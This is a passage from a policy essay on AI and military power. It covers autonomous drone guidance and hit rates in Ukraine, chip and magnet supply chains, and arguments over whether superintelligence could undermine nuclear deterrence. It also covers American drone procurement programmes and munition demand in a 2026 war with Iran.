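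A guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs about $70, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025). If it raised a $500 drone's hit rate from 20% to 60%, the cost per hit, including the module, would fall from $2,500 to $950, a reduction few factories could match in a decade of lowering their own costs.

The reported gains are even larger than in this example. DroneXL cites preliminary data from one brigade in which the hit rate rose from 20% to 80%. Bondar's earlier report for CSIS, quoted in Breaking Defense (2025), gives a rise from 10–20% to around 70–80% for drones with autonomous navigation. These figures may overstate the improvement, because manufacturers benefit from reporting high hit rates and a brigade may give new equipment to its best crews or save it for easy targets.

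National figures suggest that the average drone hits its target much less than 70% of the time. Between January and late October 2026, Ukraine built about 23 FPV drones for each Russian casualty it attributes to drones. If 70% of them had hit, there would have been about 16 hits per casualty, which seems too many even allowing for attacks on vehicles and buildings and for targets that take several hits. A large share of the drones probably had no autonomous guidance, never flew, or failed before the software could take over.

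Better guidance software can make up for a large deficit in numbers, but only until the enemy has it too. A side with 1,000 drones and a hit rate of 60% gets as many hits as a side with 3,000 drones and a hit rate of 20%. Once both sides reach 60%, the larger force gets three times as many hits. A side can also make such a large gain only once, because accuracy, unlike production, has a ceiling: a hit rate cannot exceed 100%. An army that starts at 20% can increase its hits at most fivefold, and one that starts at 80% can add at most another quarter.

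Drones that fly themselves can also attack all at once, which brings an army closer to the advantage that the square law gives a larger force. This favours the side that builds the most drones. Autonomy also helps a country that is short of soldiers, which is why Ukrainian developers want it. The Kyiv Independent puts Russia's usual advantage in manpower at about three to one.

Kostiuk and colleagues expect the advantage to go to whoever first applies AI to drones on a mass scale. Heorhii Volkov, a Ukrainian drone commander interviewed in CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*, considers the two sides roughly equal in technology, with Ukraine quicker to make changes and Russia better at mass production. Leads in the war so far have been short-lived, which fits Volkov's description better.

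### What runs short next

Targets may run out before anything else does. At a hit rate of 60%, the hypothetical army with 27,400 drones a day would hit more than 16,000 targets daily. By comparison, Russia loses roughly 1,200 soldiers a day, and many of the targets still worth hitting are hard to find. Volkov says Russian gun crews bury their barrels and cover them with branches, so the unit usually attacks the trucks that bring the shells.

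AI also helps find targets by scanning drone video and satellite images for vehicles. Kostiuk and colleagues say this has cut the time from observation to decision from days to minutes. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that AI replaces 99% of the human labour in analysing sound and text. Finding more real targets lets an army get more use out of the drones it already has, while producing more drones doesn't help if it has run out of targets.

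Someone also has to bring the drones within range of the enemy. A pilot in Volkov's unit told CEPA that Russian drones would destroy vehicles at the launch position, so they drop supplies some distance away and the crew walks the remaining five to seven kilometres. A position may hold 40 to 50 spare batteries. If each position could launch 50 drones a day, the invented army would need about 550 positions, and carriers would have to restock every one daily. Autonomous drones can start from further back, which makes launching safer but uses up range. Volkov considers 20 kilometres the most dependable distance for the unit's strike drones. Beyond 30 kilometres, they need light winds, a small payload and nearly perfect batteries.

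Communications remain a problem for groups of drones. A single drone that steers itself at the end of its flight can do without a radio link, but drones that share out targets have to exchange messages, and Kostiuk and colleagues list saturated networks among the main obstacles to larger groups. The V2U's painted markings don't rely on radio, but they probably can't carry much information.

Maintenance also gets harder. Technicians have to tune a guidance module to one type of airframe, so a crew cannot move it to a different type of drone in the field. The crew also has to choose a day or night camera and the right attack program for the mission. Terrain images go out of date when snow falls or shelling flattens a village. The head of Vermeer, a company that makes navigation systems for Ukraine, told Euromaidan Press that its neural network is one of about 36 things that have to work together.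 An army that replaces pilots with software therefore needs more engineers close to the front, and they are not easy to train either.

Computer chips could limit a manufacturing state in a way that motors and airframes do not. The Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia drones, a Jetson Orin, costs several hundred dollars, perhaps as much as an entire FPV drone. At $300 each, ten million a year would cost $3 billion, compared with $700 million for the same number of $70 modules. Many developers use a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer popular with hobbyists, and accept less capable software.

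Bondar examined 705 AI-related components from Russian drones and found that American companies had supplied 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory. Chinese companies had supplied less than 9% of all the components. But both Russia and Ukraine depend on China for motors, magnets and batteries, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. In principle, then, the United States could restrict the supply of processors and memory for autonomous drones, and China could restrict most of the other parts.

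Small chips get past export restrictions. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that a new Russian cruise missile contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer made in March 2025, long after Western governments had tightened export controls. Nvidia denies selling the computers in Russia, but acknowledges that resellers offer them widely and says it cannot track each one.

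### Mistakes, and who answers for them

The Insider reports that the Zaporizhzhia drone could not get round a building near the petrol station and exploded short of the propane tanks. When an autonomous drone comes down intact, the enemy can also recover its software. Other drones in the same attack did not detonate, and Ukrainian experts could read what was on at least one of the computers because Russia had not encrypted it.

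Misidentification is more common than such crashes. Volkov says trees confuse the targeting software, which sometimes mistakes the glint of a puddle for a vehicle, so operators double-check what the drone has locked on to. An officer of Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests the AI regularly missed targets that human pilots could see, including tanks. After Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in 2025, Russia put tyres and unusual paint on its bombers to make them harder for machines to recognise.

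Developers answer that the models improve with every mission. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, says its model identifies Russian vehicles with more than 80% certainty, and he expects the next version to match the best pilots. But a model's certainty about a picture can differ from how often it is right, and when real targets are rare, even a model that recognizes them well can make mostly wrong choices.

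Suppose a drone flies over 1,000 objects, of which 10 are military vehicles. Its software recognises 90% of them and mistakes 2% of the other objects for military vehicles. It then reports 9 real targets and about 20 false ones, so more than two thirds of its choices are wrong. Software that only guides the drone over the last few hundred metres avoids this problem because a person has already picked the target. Full autonomy is also less risky where nearly everything of a given shape is hostile, such as in the sky above a city under drone attack, than on a road that civilians use.

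The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whether a pilot or a program steers the weapon. Kostiuk and colleagues argue that because no legal framework makes a machine responsible, a human operator has to remain accountable for lethal force. Some developers also see no need for full autonomy. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of the Ukrainian drone software company Sine Engineering, told the Kyiv Independent that the company was not pursuing it, and pointed out that Tesla had worked on self-driving cars for ten years with enormous resources. Hipp, by contrast, welcomes truly autonomous warfare because it would no longer put soldiers' lives at risk.

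Requiring a person to approve each attack need not bring back the operator bottleneck. Spending one minute on a picture from each of 27,400 drones would take about 457 hours a day, or 57 people working eight-hour shifts. Attacks come in bursts, so the real number would be higher, but still far below the thousands of crews needed to fly the drones. However, jamming may block both the picture and the person's reply, so an army that requires approval will lose some attacks that an enemy without such a rule can carry out.

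Russia is unlikely to accept that drawback. In March 2026 its government published a draft AI law that would set rules on risk, liability and transparency from September 2027, but, as Bondar notes, the draft explicitly exempts defence and security.

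## Could superhuman weapons design give an advantage that no amount of production offsets?

In Ukraine, each new drone gave an advantage only until the enemy learned to counter it. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce weapons that a country without it could not counter. He argues in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a lead of a couple of years would be enough to defeat any rival, even one with nuclear weapons. If he is right, the country that came second could not make up for being behind by building ten times as many drones.

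### From automated researchers to a disarmed rival

The argument begins with AI that can do AI research and soon produces much better AI. The leading country ends up with the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, all more capable than the best humans. They then do a century of military research in less than ten years. Aschenbrenner compares this to an army that goes from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and then to stealth aircraft. He expects the most important inventions to be things nobody can yet imagine. By the end, the leader can find and destroy its rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them.

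Some of these steps need little more than good ideas, while others already assume an automated industry.

| Step | What Aschenbrenner expects | What it needs besides design |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research | Billions of AI scientists and engineers | Computer chips and electricity |
| Faster weapons science | A century of progress in under ten years | Laboratories and test ranges |
| Hacking | Much of an enemy's military stops working | Access to its networks |
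| New weapons | Drone swarms, missile defences, unforeseen inventions | Factories, more or fewer depending on the weapon |
| Industrial growth | Billions of drones, millions of interceptors | Robot factories |
| Defeat of nuclear forces | The leader finds hidden missiles, sabotages them and shoots down the rest | Sensors, millions of tiny drones, thousands of interceptors per missile |

Much of the last step depends on robot factories, not just research. Aschenbrenner also offers a version that needs far less industry. He writes that the first superintelligences might be enough by themselves, through hacking, smaller drone swarms that threaten an enemy's leaders, and new biological weapons. In that case, a lead of a few months could be decisive. Of his claims, this one relies most on design, and he makes it most tentatively. Of the three methods, only hacking would stop an opponent from retaliating,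 because a government whose leaders are under threat from drones or disease still has its submarines at sea.

The idea that AI will greatly speed up research has some support among AI experts. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. The idea that faster research would lead to military dominance has less support, even among people who expect superintelligence soon. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider superintelligence powerful enough to wipe out humanity, but they list turning an AI lead into a decisive advantage among the difficult challenges facing a national AI project, and treat how to do it as an open research question.

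### Better weapons and disabling weapons

A weapon can perform better in the same fight, like a fighter that shoots down nine aircraft for every one lost, or it can end the fight by taking away the opponent's ability to respond. Disabling weapons of the second kind include a cyberattack that cuts an air force off from its commanders, a disarming strike that destroys an enemy's nuclear forces before they launch, and a missile defence that stops everything the enemy fires.

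In Lanchester's square law, which compares αA² with βB², a better weapon raises α, and the enemy can make up for it by fielding more weapons, which raises B. An enemy facing aircraft 10,000 times as lethal as its own would need a little more than 100 times as many. No country is likely to manage that against the United States, so a large enough gap in quality could be decisive in practice, even though enough production would always offset it in principle.

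A disabling weapon reduces β, the rate at which each enemy unit does damage, to zero, so βB² is also zero however large B is. If an army's 100,000 drones all fail to start, it gains nothing when its factories deliver another 100,000 with the same fault.

A weapon could give an advantage that no amount of production offsets only if one attack reaches every target, for instance because they all run the same software, and the effect lasts. Suppose a cyberattack paralyses an enemy for two days, and the attacker has 500 aircraft that can each destroy two targets a day. The attacker can destroy 2,000 targets before the enemy's networks recover. An enemy that started with 2,000 aircraft and launchers would have none left, but one that started with 10,000 would still have 8,000. Production therefore still matters, because it determines how many targets the attacker can destroy in those two days and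 how many aircraft and launchers the defender has left.

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes a related distinction between two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue others without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also remove the nuclear threat, leaving rivals at the leader's mercy. Subnuclear dominance would be enough to defeat most countries, since they have no nuclear weapons, but not Russia or China.

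### What a decisive advantage requires

*The Manhattan Trap* sets two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The first is a very rapid or sudden leap in military capability. If the gains came gradually, other states could keep up by running their own projects, and they would see the outcome coming early enough to interfere. The second is that superintelligence must undermine existing deterrents, above all a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. The paper assumes for the sake of argument that both conditions hold, in order to show how dangerous a race would then be.

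According to a LawAI commentary, nuclear deterrence is the most important element of the AI race, and the winner will not rule the world if AGI leaves deterrence intact. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made a similar case to 80,000 Hours in 2026. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the combined economies of the United States and South Korea are roughly 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Neither advantage has let Washington impose its will on a nuclear-armed opponent on issues the opponent cares about deeply.

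A country facing superhuman weapons design might therefore not need to match it with production. It needs a fairly small number of nuclear weapons that would survive an attack, which strategists call a *second-strike capability*. Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways an attacker could remove that capability. It could destroy the whole arsenal at once, cut the links between leaders and their nuclear forces, or build a missile defence good enough to stop whatever is left.

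### Finding every submarine and launcher

Submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to find. They can stay underwater for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Sound carries further, but modern submarines are quieter than the noise around them. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that submarines sometimes collide because neither can hear the other. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, including satellites and underwater drones. Defenders could respond with jamming and decoys, and could put their own sensors around the waters where their submarines patrol.

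Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. AI seems better suited to finding these. Intelligence agencies already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine, and software trained on pictures of the trucks could greatly reduce the area to search. Lalwani replies that many countermeasures, such as netting over roads or dummy trucks, are cheap and simple. A country can use them without advanced AI.

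The attacker's main difficulty is having to destroy every target. Suppose a country has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each submarine and a 99% chance of destroying each launcher. If the chances are independent, the attacker has about a 22% chance of destroying them all. If the defender doubles both forces, the chance falls to about 5%. To have a 90% chance of destroying all of the original 110 targets, the attacker would need about a 99.9% chance of destroying each one.

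Having more submarines therefore helps the defender more here than under the square law, as long as the attacker has to deal with each one separately. A new detection method could change this if it exposed all of them at once. But the method could also make the same errors everywhere, so a decoy that worked against it once could work wherever it was used.

Some strategists think an attacker would not need to destroy an enemy's entire arsenal. Winter-Levy describes a long-running dispute between the classic theory of mutual destruction, which holds that retaliation with even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would be unbearable, and the "damage limitation" school, which sees a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. American policy has long followed the damage limitation school. If leaders think that way, AI could give a state leverage well before that state could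 guarantee a perfect strike. Better sensors cannot settle how much damage is acceptable, because that is a political question.

### Missile defence and command networks

Aschenbrenner points to the night in April 2024 when Israel and its allies stopped about 99% of some 300 Iranian drones and missiles. At that rate three get through, which would do limited damage with ordinary warheads but could destroy three cities with nuclear ones. Defending a continent against long-range missiles is also much harder than defending a small country against slower weapons. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. AI could make interceptors lighter and help tell warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn the difference from data on enemy decoys, which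 the enemy has good reason to hide or falsify.

Command networks are the most plausible target for an attack that rests on design alone, since it could be carried out mostly with software. The American network has more than 150 systems, and Winter-Levy considers the cyber risk the hardest part of the problem to assess. He thinks a successful attack could at least delay a response. But better software would not destroy a bunker 700 metres underground, and some countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to retaliate. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system to trigger retaliation if an attack destroyed the leadership.

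According to Rendall and colleagues, James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such attacks even if a superintelligence plans them. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick that concludes missile submarines will probably remain reliable for 20 years or more. Both judgements are reasonable for the methods people can foresee. But any 20-year forecast assumes a pace of research, and Aschenbrenner argues that this pace will change.

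### The case that cost is the real obstacle

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed recent argument on Aschenbrenner's side. It lists six things a disarming attacker must do at once, from destroying submarines to overcoming the moral taboo on nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that all six are physically possible but have been too expensive on the necessary scale, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics. The leader could then afford large satellite networks, fleets of underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in space.

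The argument depends on how much each side must spend to counter the other's next weapon. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender goes bankrupt first. If AI lowers the price of the interceptor to $100,000, the missile builder goes bankrupt first instead. But that would require a hundredfold reduction, and Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. A rival could still add decoys that cost much less than either.

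Even a tenfold reduction in costs is a lot to expect. Pimpale finds from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, that research and development takes 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21% to 22%. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall to between a half and a third of today's. To reach a tenth, the companies would also have to cut what they spend on building and launching by two thirds or more. Pimpale thinks much of this spending would shrink too, because suppliers' prices include the cost of their own engineering. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. But part of the difference pays for testing, some of it physical.

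Pimpale's route to a decisive advantage therefore depends on production. AI would matter by making satellites and interceptors cheap enough to build by the thousand. A country with large factories and good enough AI might do that as well as the country with the best AI.

### Experiments and tests

Engineers test weapons because their calculations always leave something out, but simulation can replace many tests where the physics is familiar and measurements are plentiful. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, cites two examples of AI's effect on simulation and prediction. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times as fast as traditional simulations, a speed that faster computers alone would not have reached until about 2045. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins,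 reached an accuracy that would have taken until the 2070s at earlier rates of progress.

Both systems learned from decades of existing measurements. No such data exists for a weapon that works on a new principle. Testing is therefore likely to take longest for the unforeseen inventions on which Aschenbrenner relies most, and to matter less for improvements to familiar aircraft and missiles. A superintelligence could choose its experiments better than people do and run more of them in parallel, but it would still need laboratories. A country that wanted a hundred times as many experiments would first have to build or automate a great deal of equipment.

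An attacker also cannot rehearse a disarming strike. Practising on another country's submarines, or testing malicious software on its nuclear command network, would risk starting the war the attacker hopes to win in one blow. The attacker has to use a model of the target, and Winter-Levy points out that such a model is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. Lalwani asks 80,000 Hours listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Would the president believe this and launch hundreds of warheads because of it? American leaders did not attack the Soviet Union even when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

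All of this applies less strongly to a threat. Pimpale expects a country that could probably win a nuclear war to gain enormous bargaining power without firing anything. The rival's leaders would then have to decide whether the country was bluffing, and they could not test its claim either.

### Information that the AI does not have

Burdette and his colleagues at RAND see missing information as the main limit on what AI can do in war. According to ScienceBlog's summary of their study, even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it lacks or escape the basic limits of reasoning under uncertainty. If two trucks look identical to every available sensor and only one carries a missile, a more intelligent AI still could not tell which one. It might suggest a better sensor, but somebody would then have to build it and get it close enough to the trucks.

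The AI-run deception that the RAND team expects would make the search harder still. The team's "fog of war machines" would reveal some real forces among many false ones, so that the enemy's software finds too many possible answers. An earlier article in War on the Rocks describes how a defender can also add signs of fakery to its real radio traffic. Software that detects fakes has to learn from genuine examples, so the enemy's AI learns to ignore the real traffic.

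RAND's mathematical argument, that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, is less convincing. NP-hardness describes how hard a problem can be in the worst case. Planning the shortest route for a delivery van is also NP-hard, yet ordinary software routinely finds good routes. An approximate picture of the enemy might be enough to win a tank battle, but it would probably not be enough for a disarming strike, because a single missed launcher could destroy a city.

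A good reply to the point about missing information is that the attacker may already have more of it than the defender thinks. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI could work out secrets from facts that nobody protects. They distinguish secrets about people, such as what a cabinet decided, from secrets about the physical world, which a clever enough researcher can rediscover without stealing anything. British intelligence, for example, invented a form of encryption and hid it for years, until outsiders published the same idea. A submarine's position is a different sort of secret, because physics can't reveal where its captain chose to go. But an AI that recognised the habits of crews and supply ships could narrow the search.

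### Mathematics, software and the physical world

By late 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which is evidence that it can do more than rearrange what people already know. Generous and colleagues explain that mathematics was likely to come early because, when answers are easy to check, an AI can try an enormous number of ideas and keep the one that works. They estimate that a small team of specialists might spend a million dollars to produce one promising new approach to a hard problem in code-breaking, while an AI system could generate and test a thousand approaches for a few hundred dollars. The AI would therefore be worth using even if each attempt had a tiny chance of success.

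Much of hacking is similar, because an attacker can often test a flaw on a copy of the software. Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model, which showed how well AI can find such flaws. Cyberattack is therefore the strongest part of the case for an advantage from design. Still, Pimpale doubts that an attacker could hack a nuclear warning system outright, and expects at most confusion or delay. States do not make copies of their command networks available for attackers to test. AI can also help defenders, and the RAND team thinks it could remove many flaws before anyone installs the software.

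AI is further behind in engineering than in software. Pimpale calls its abilities outside software much more nascent, though Anthropic has begun training its models on electrical engineering and has demonstrated their skill at 3D modelling. Generous and colleagues report that NASA uses AI in designing complex systems and that the large chip companies use it to lay out chips. They also report that AI has identified nearly 400,000 new compounds as stable, which would have taken more than a century at the earlier rate of discovery. But a laboratory still has to make a predicted compound and test whether it is useful, for example as armour or a stealth coating.

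There is very little evidence either way about physical research on weapons. In November 2025 Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but said that a country that had made one would keep it secret. Three months later Pruet and colleagues found promising work on superconductors, which could make submarines easier to detect, but no confirmed breakthrough. They wrote that there were very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it. They contrasted Microsoft's goal of compressing 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25 with a warning from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI might even slow science down by making good predictions from wrong theories.

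The successes in mathematics make the first step of Aschenbrenner's argument, automated researchers with superhuman ability, much more believable than it was in 2024. They are much weaker evidence for the later steps, because a computer can check a proof on its own, but engineers have to build and fly an interceptor to test it.

### How fast the other side can respond

Even a large advantage may not last long enough to use, but slow physical work also delays defenders. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast, which would bring a century's worth of progress by 2040. The United States began building the first of its new Columbia-class missile submarines in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to use the class until late in the century. According to Generous and colleagues, even modest changes to a warhead usually take a decade.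 A country that relied on such programmes to restore its deterrent could be years too late.

The defender might not have to rely on defenses that take decades to build, since dummy trucks and nets take only weeks. The attacker also faces delays, because it must build equipment, train crews and convince its leaders. Generous and colleagues also believe that the United States could probably always keep some way to retaliate by preparing many different kinds of response, including ones it has developed but never deployed. They warn that this could start a dangerous arms race.

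Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast a threatened state adapts. If the advantage develops faster than the state adapts, a dangerous period follows. Something like this happened between the 1960s and the 1980s. The Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter, and the US Navy became better at tracking them than most people realise, though it still could not have found them all.

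The next such window might be harder to notice. Rivals can watch a country launch thousands of satellites or fill the sea with sensors, and start preparing before the work is finished. If an AI suddenly became much better at reading the images and signals an intelligence agency already collects, nothing visible would change, so rivals might not know that they needed more decoys.

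## Who can build drones, robots and munitions at scale today?

China has the largest manufacturing industry in the world. Its factories make a third of the world's products, according to the Dutch technology site IO+, while the American share is around 15%. China's lead is greater in small multi-rotor drones, the kind both armies use most in Ukraine. China supplies about 80% of the world market for these drones, according to *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a RUSI study of where drone parts come from.

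### Factories and robots

Industrial robots are easier to compare across countries than factories, because one industry body counts them in every country. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 59% of the world total and about nine times the American number. Installations rose by 20% in China and 12% in the United States. *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026) reports that they fell by 11% in the European Union.

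| | China | United States | Europe | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots installed, 2024 | 295,000 | About 34,000 | 67,800 in the EU | No comparable count |
| Robots installed, 2025 | 354,000 | Almost 38,500 | About 60,000 in the EU | No comparable count |
| Small drones | 8 to 15 million of all types expected in 2026 | Just under 200,000 military drones on order by February 2027 | Tens of thousands bought by all NATO members up to 2025 | 6 to 7 million FPV drones expected in 2026 |

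The numbers in the last row measure different things. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) gives the Chinese estimate, and most of those drones are presumably for filming and farming. The Ukrainian estimate comes from an American official and is lower than estimates from Ukraine. But the American and European numbers are so much smaller that better statistics would hardly change the comparison.

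American factories use robots more intensively than Chinese ones. The International Federation of Robotics counts 307 robots per 10,000 factory workers in the United States and 166 in China. China leads in total robots because its industry is larger. It had 2,027,000 robots at work in 2024, according to the federation's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). At 166 per 10,000, that implies about 122 million factory workers. China's stock of robots had doubled in three years.

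China also builds many of its own robots. Chinese manufacturers supplied 195,000 of the robots installed in China in 2025, five times the number the United States installed from all suppliers. American factories buy most of their robots from Japanese and European firms.

Humanoid robots are still too rare to affect the comparison. Worldwide sales in 2025 were probably below 20,000, mostly by Chinese firms, compared with more than 600,000 industrial robots. Ships matter much more. Chinese yards build more than half of the world's merchant tonnage and American yards well under 1%, so China could repair and replace ships much faster than the United States in a long naval war.

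The number of robots a country has is a better guide to how fast it could expand its industry than to how many weapons it can build now, because many robots weld cars. Ukraine assembles millions of drones largely by hand, which it can do because labour and Chinese parts are both cheap. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites a Kyiv manufacturer who said its average worker earns $500 a month. A comparable American worker earns more than $5,000.

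### One small drone, part by part

An FPV drone with four rotors has a frame, four motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and two small circuit boards. One board, the flight controller, uses the pilot's commands and its own sensors to calculate how the drone should move. The other, the speed controller, adjusts the power to each motor. Almost anyone can buy and assemble these parts, but it is much harder to do so without buying from China.

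| Part | Where Chinese supply matters | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | China produces about 90% of the world's neodymium, the metal in their magnets | Other magnets can cost ten times as much |
| Flight and speed controllers | Chinese boards, and chips that European firms also make in China | About $180 for the pair instead of $70 |
| Video transmission chips | Chinese suppliers make them to designs by DJI, the largest drone company | Taiwanese firms pay up to ten times as much |
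| Thermal camera | Lenses need germanium, and China dominates its supply | A North American manufacturer reports major trouble getting any |
| Battery | China makes most of the world's lithium cells | The American firm Skydio lost its supply in 2024 |

The motors are the clearest example. A hobbyist can wind one at home and make the housing with a 3D printer. Allan Evans, head of the American company Unusual Machines, told Tollast that the hard part is making 10,000 identical motors, testing them all and keeping the price down, which Chinese firms have spent 30 years learning to do.

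Drone motors need permanent magnets, so motor factories alone are not enough. Tollast and a drone specialist estimate that the drones Ukraine and NATO plan to buy could require 576 tonnes of these magnets a year by 2027. European plants were expected to make about 2,000 tonnes in 2025, and the car industry had first claim on the early orders. American production covered roughly a tenth of American demand. A large wind turbine can contain several hundred kilograms of magnets. At 500 kilograms each, 576 tonnes would be enough for about 1,150 turbines. In an emergency, governments could therefore divert magnets from turbines and electric cars to drones, provided they still had a magnet industry.

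Chips are harder to trace. Many flight controllers use a processor from STMicroelectronics, a European company that has expanded its production in China to keep costs down. In an American government survey, 44% of companies could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese plants. These chips are older and simpler than the ones that run AI models, so America's lead in advanced processors does not help much.

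China has begun to use this position. It withheld batteries from Skydio, limited Ukraine's access to magnets and restricted exports of germanium. In 2024 it twice reasserted its ban on exporting drone technology for military use, but the ban has not affected Russia and Ukraine equally. In one six-month period, direct shipments of Chinese drones to Russia were worth 72 times what Ukraine bought. Ukrainian buyers of fibre-optic cable told reporters that Russians had outbid them after the seller had accepted the Ukrainian offer.

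So far the restrictions have raised prices without stopping production. Some components cost three times as much by early 2024, yet Ukraine built far more drones in each of the next two years. A war between China and the United States would threaten production much more, because China would have no reason to keep selling to its enemy's allies. Tollast thinks NATO countries would struggle to find substitutes and would need years to build reliable supply chains of their own.

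### American attempts to build in quantity

The United States has also restricted its own supply of parts through a 2019 law that bans Chinese flight controllers, radios, cameras and several other parts from military drones. The Pentagon planned to pay $5,000 per drone in its first large order and $2,300 in its last, about five to ten times the price of a $500 Ukrainian drone. One manufacturer told Steckler that the ban makes building drones in America "literally 100 times more expensive", which cannot be true of a whole drone at these prices.

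The first big programme, Replicator, began in 2023 under President Biden and was supposed to deliver several thousand cheap autonomous systems by August 2025. By then it had delivered only hundreds, most of them Switchblades, small American attack drones that cost about $100,000 each and had performed poorly in Ukraine. Two officials who worked on Replicator mainly blamed the way the Pentagon had organised it. The programme had no budget of its own, so the armed services paid, and a committee of their officers chose the aircraft. Separate offices managed the Switchblade's airframe and its warhead.

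The Drone Dominance Program, which followed, was meant to avoid this. Companies compete in trials called Gauntlets, where military operators fly the drones, and the winners get orders. Under the original plan, described in the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, twelve companies would build 30,000 drones in the first phase, and the five remaining companies would build 150,000 between them in the fourth. The planned total, often given as 340,000 by 2027, has since shrunk. In September 2026, Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* gave the goal as more than 200,000.

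Deliveries have been slow too. The companies were supposed to deliver the whole first order within four and a half months. By 25 August 2026, after more than five months, they had delivered 13,440 of 22,320 drones, and only three of the eleven companies had finished (Roblin, 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). Some of the delivered drones were still waiting for inspection. The Pentagon estimates that Ukraine builds about 500,000 FPV drones a month, a rate at which 13,440 would take roughly 20 hours.

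Roblin thinks the most likely cause is a shortage of permitted motors, batteries, sensors and chips. The shortage is partly deliberate, because the Pentagon wants large orders to persuade American suppliers to expand, and it may worsen before it eases. Travis Metz, who runs the programme, told Reuters that the vast majority of the drones in an earlier phase probably had Chinese motors. The second Gauntlet banned Chinese motors and battery packs.

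In the first Gauntlet, only 24% of drones flew 10 kilometres. In the second, all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres, and the Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. It also requires Ukrainian competitors to manufacture in the United States if they want further orders, which should bring in some of their experience. Metz expects going from zero to 200,000 drones to be harder than growing further. This is plausible for assembly, which a company can expand by hiring workers and renting space, but less so for magnets and chips, which require new mines, refineries and plants.

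The Army has a separate goal of a million drones by 2028. SkyFoundry, a partnership with private firms, is meant to produce or buy millions within two to three years. Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll, in remarks reported by UNITED24 Media, put more weight on being able to start mass production quickly when a war begins. That makes sense because a drone may be out of date within a year. But spare capacity only helps if parts suppliers can expand as fast as the assembly plants, and in 2026 they could not keep up with an order for 22,320 drones.

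### What the war with Iran demanded

The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026, showed how AI can increase the demand for munitions. Palantir's targeting system, Maven, searches images and other intelligence for targets. According to an American intelligence official whom Steckler cites, image recognition raised the number of targets the military could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's Claude model to Maven raised it to 5,000. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

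They could not continue at that rate. In the first 38 days the United States struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. Ferguson notes that American factories make only hundreds or thousands of each type of missile a year. If every target took one missile of a type built at 1,000 a year, a year's production would last about three days at 340 targets a day and less than five hours at 5,000 a day. Guided bombs are cheaper and more plentiful, so aircraft can keep striking for longer once they can fly safely over the enemy. The shortage is therefore worst in the long-range missiles that a force needs first.

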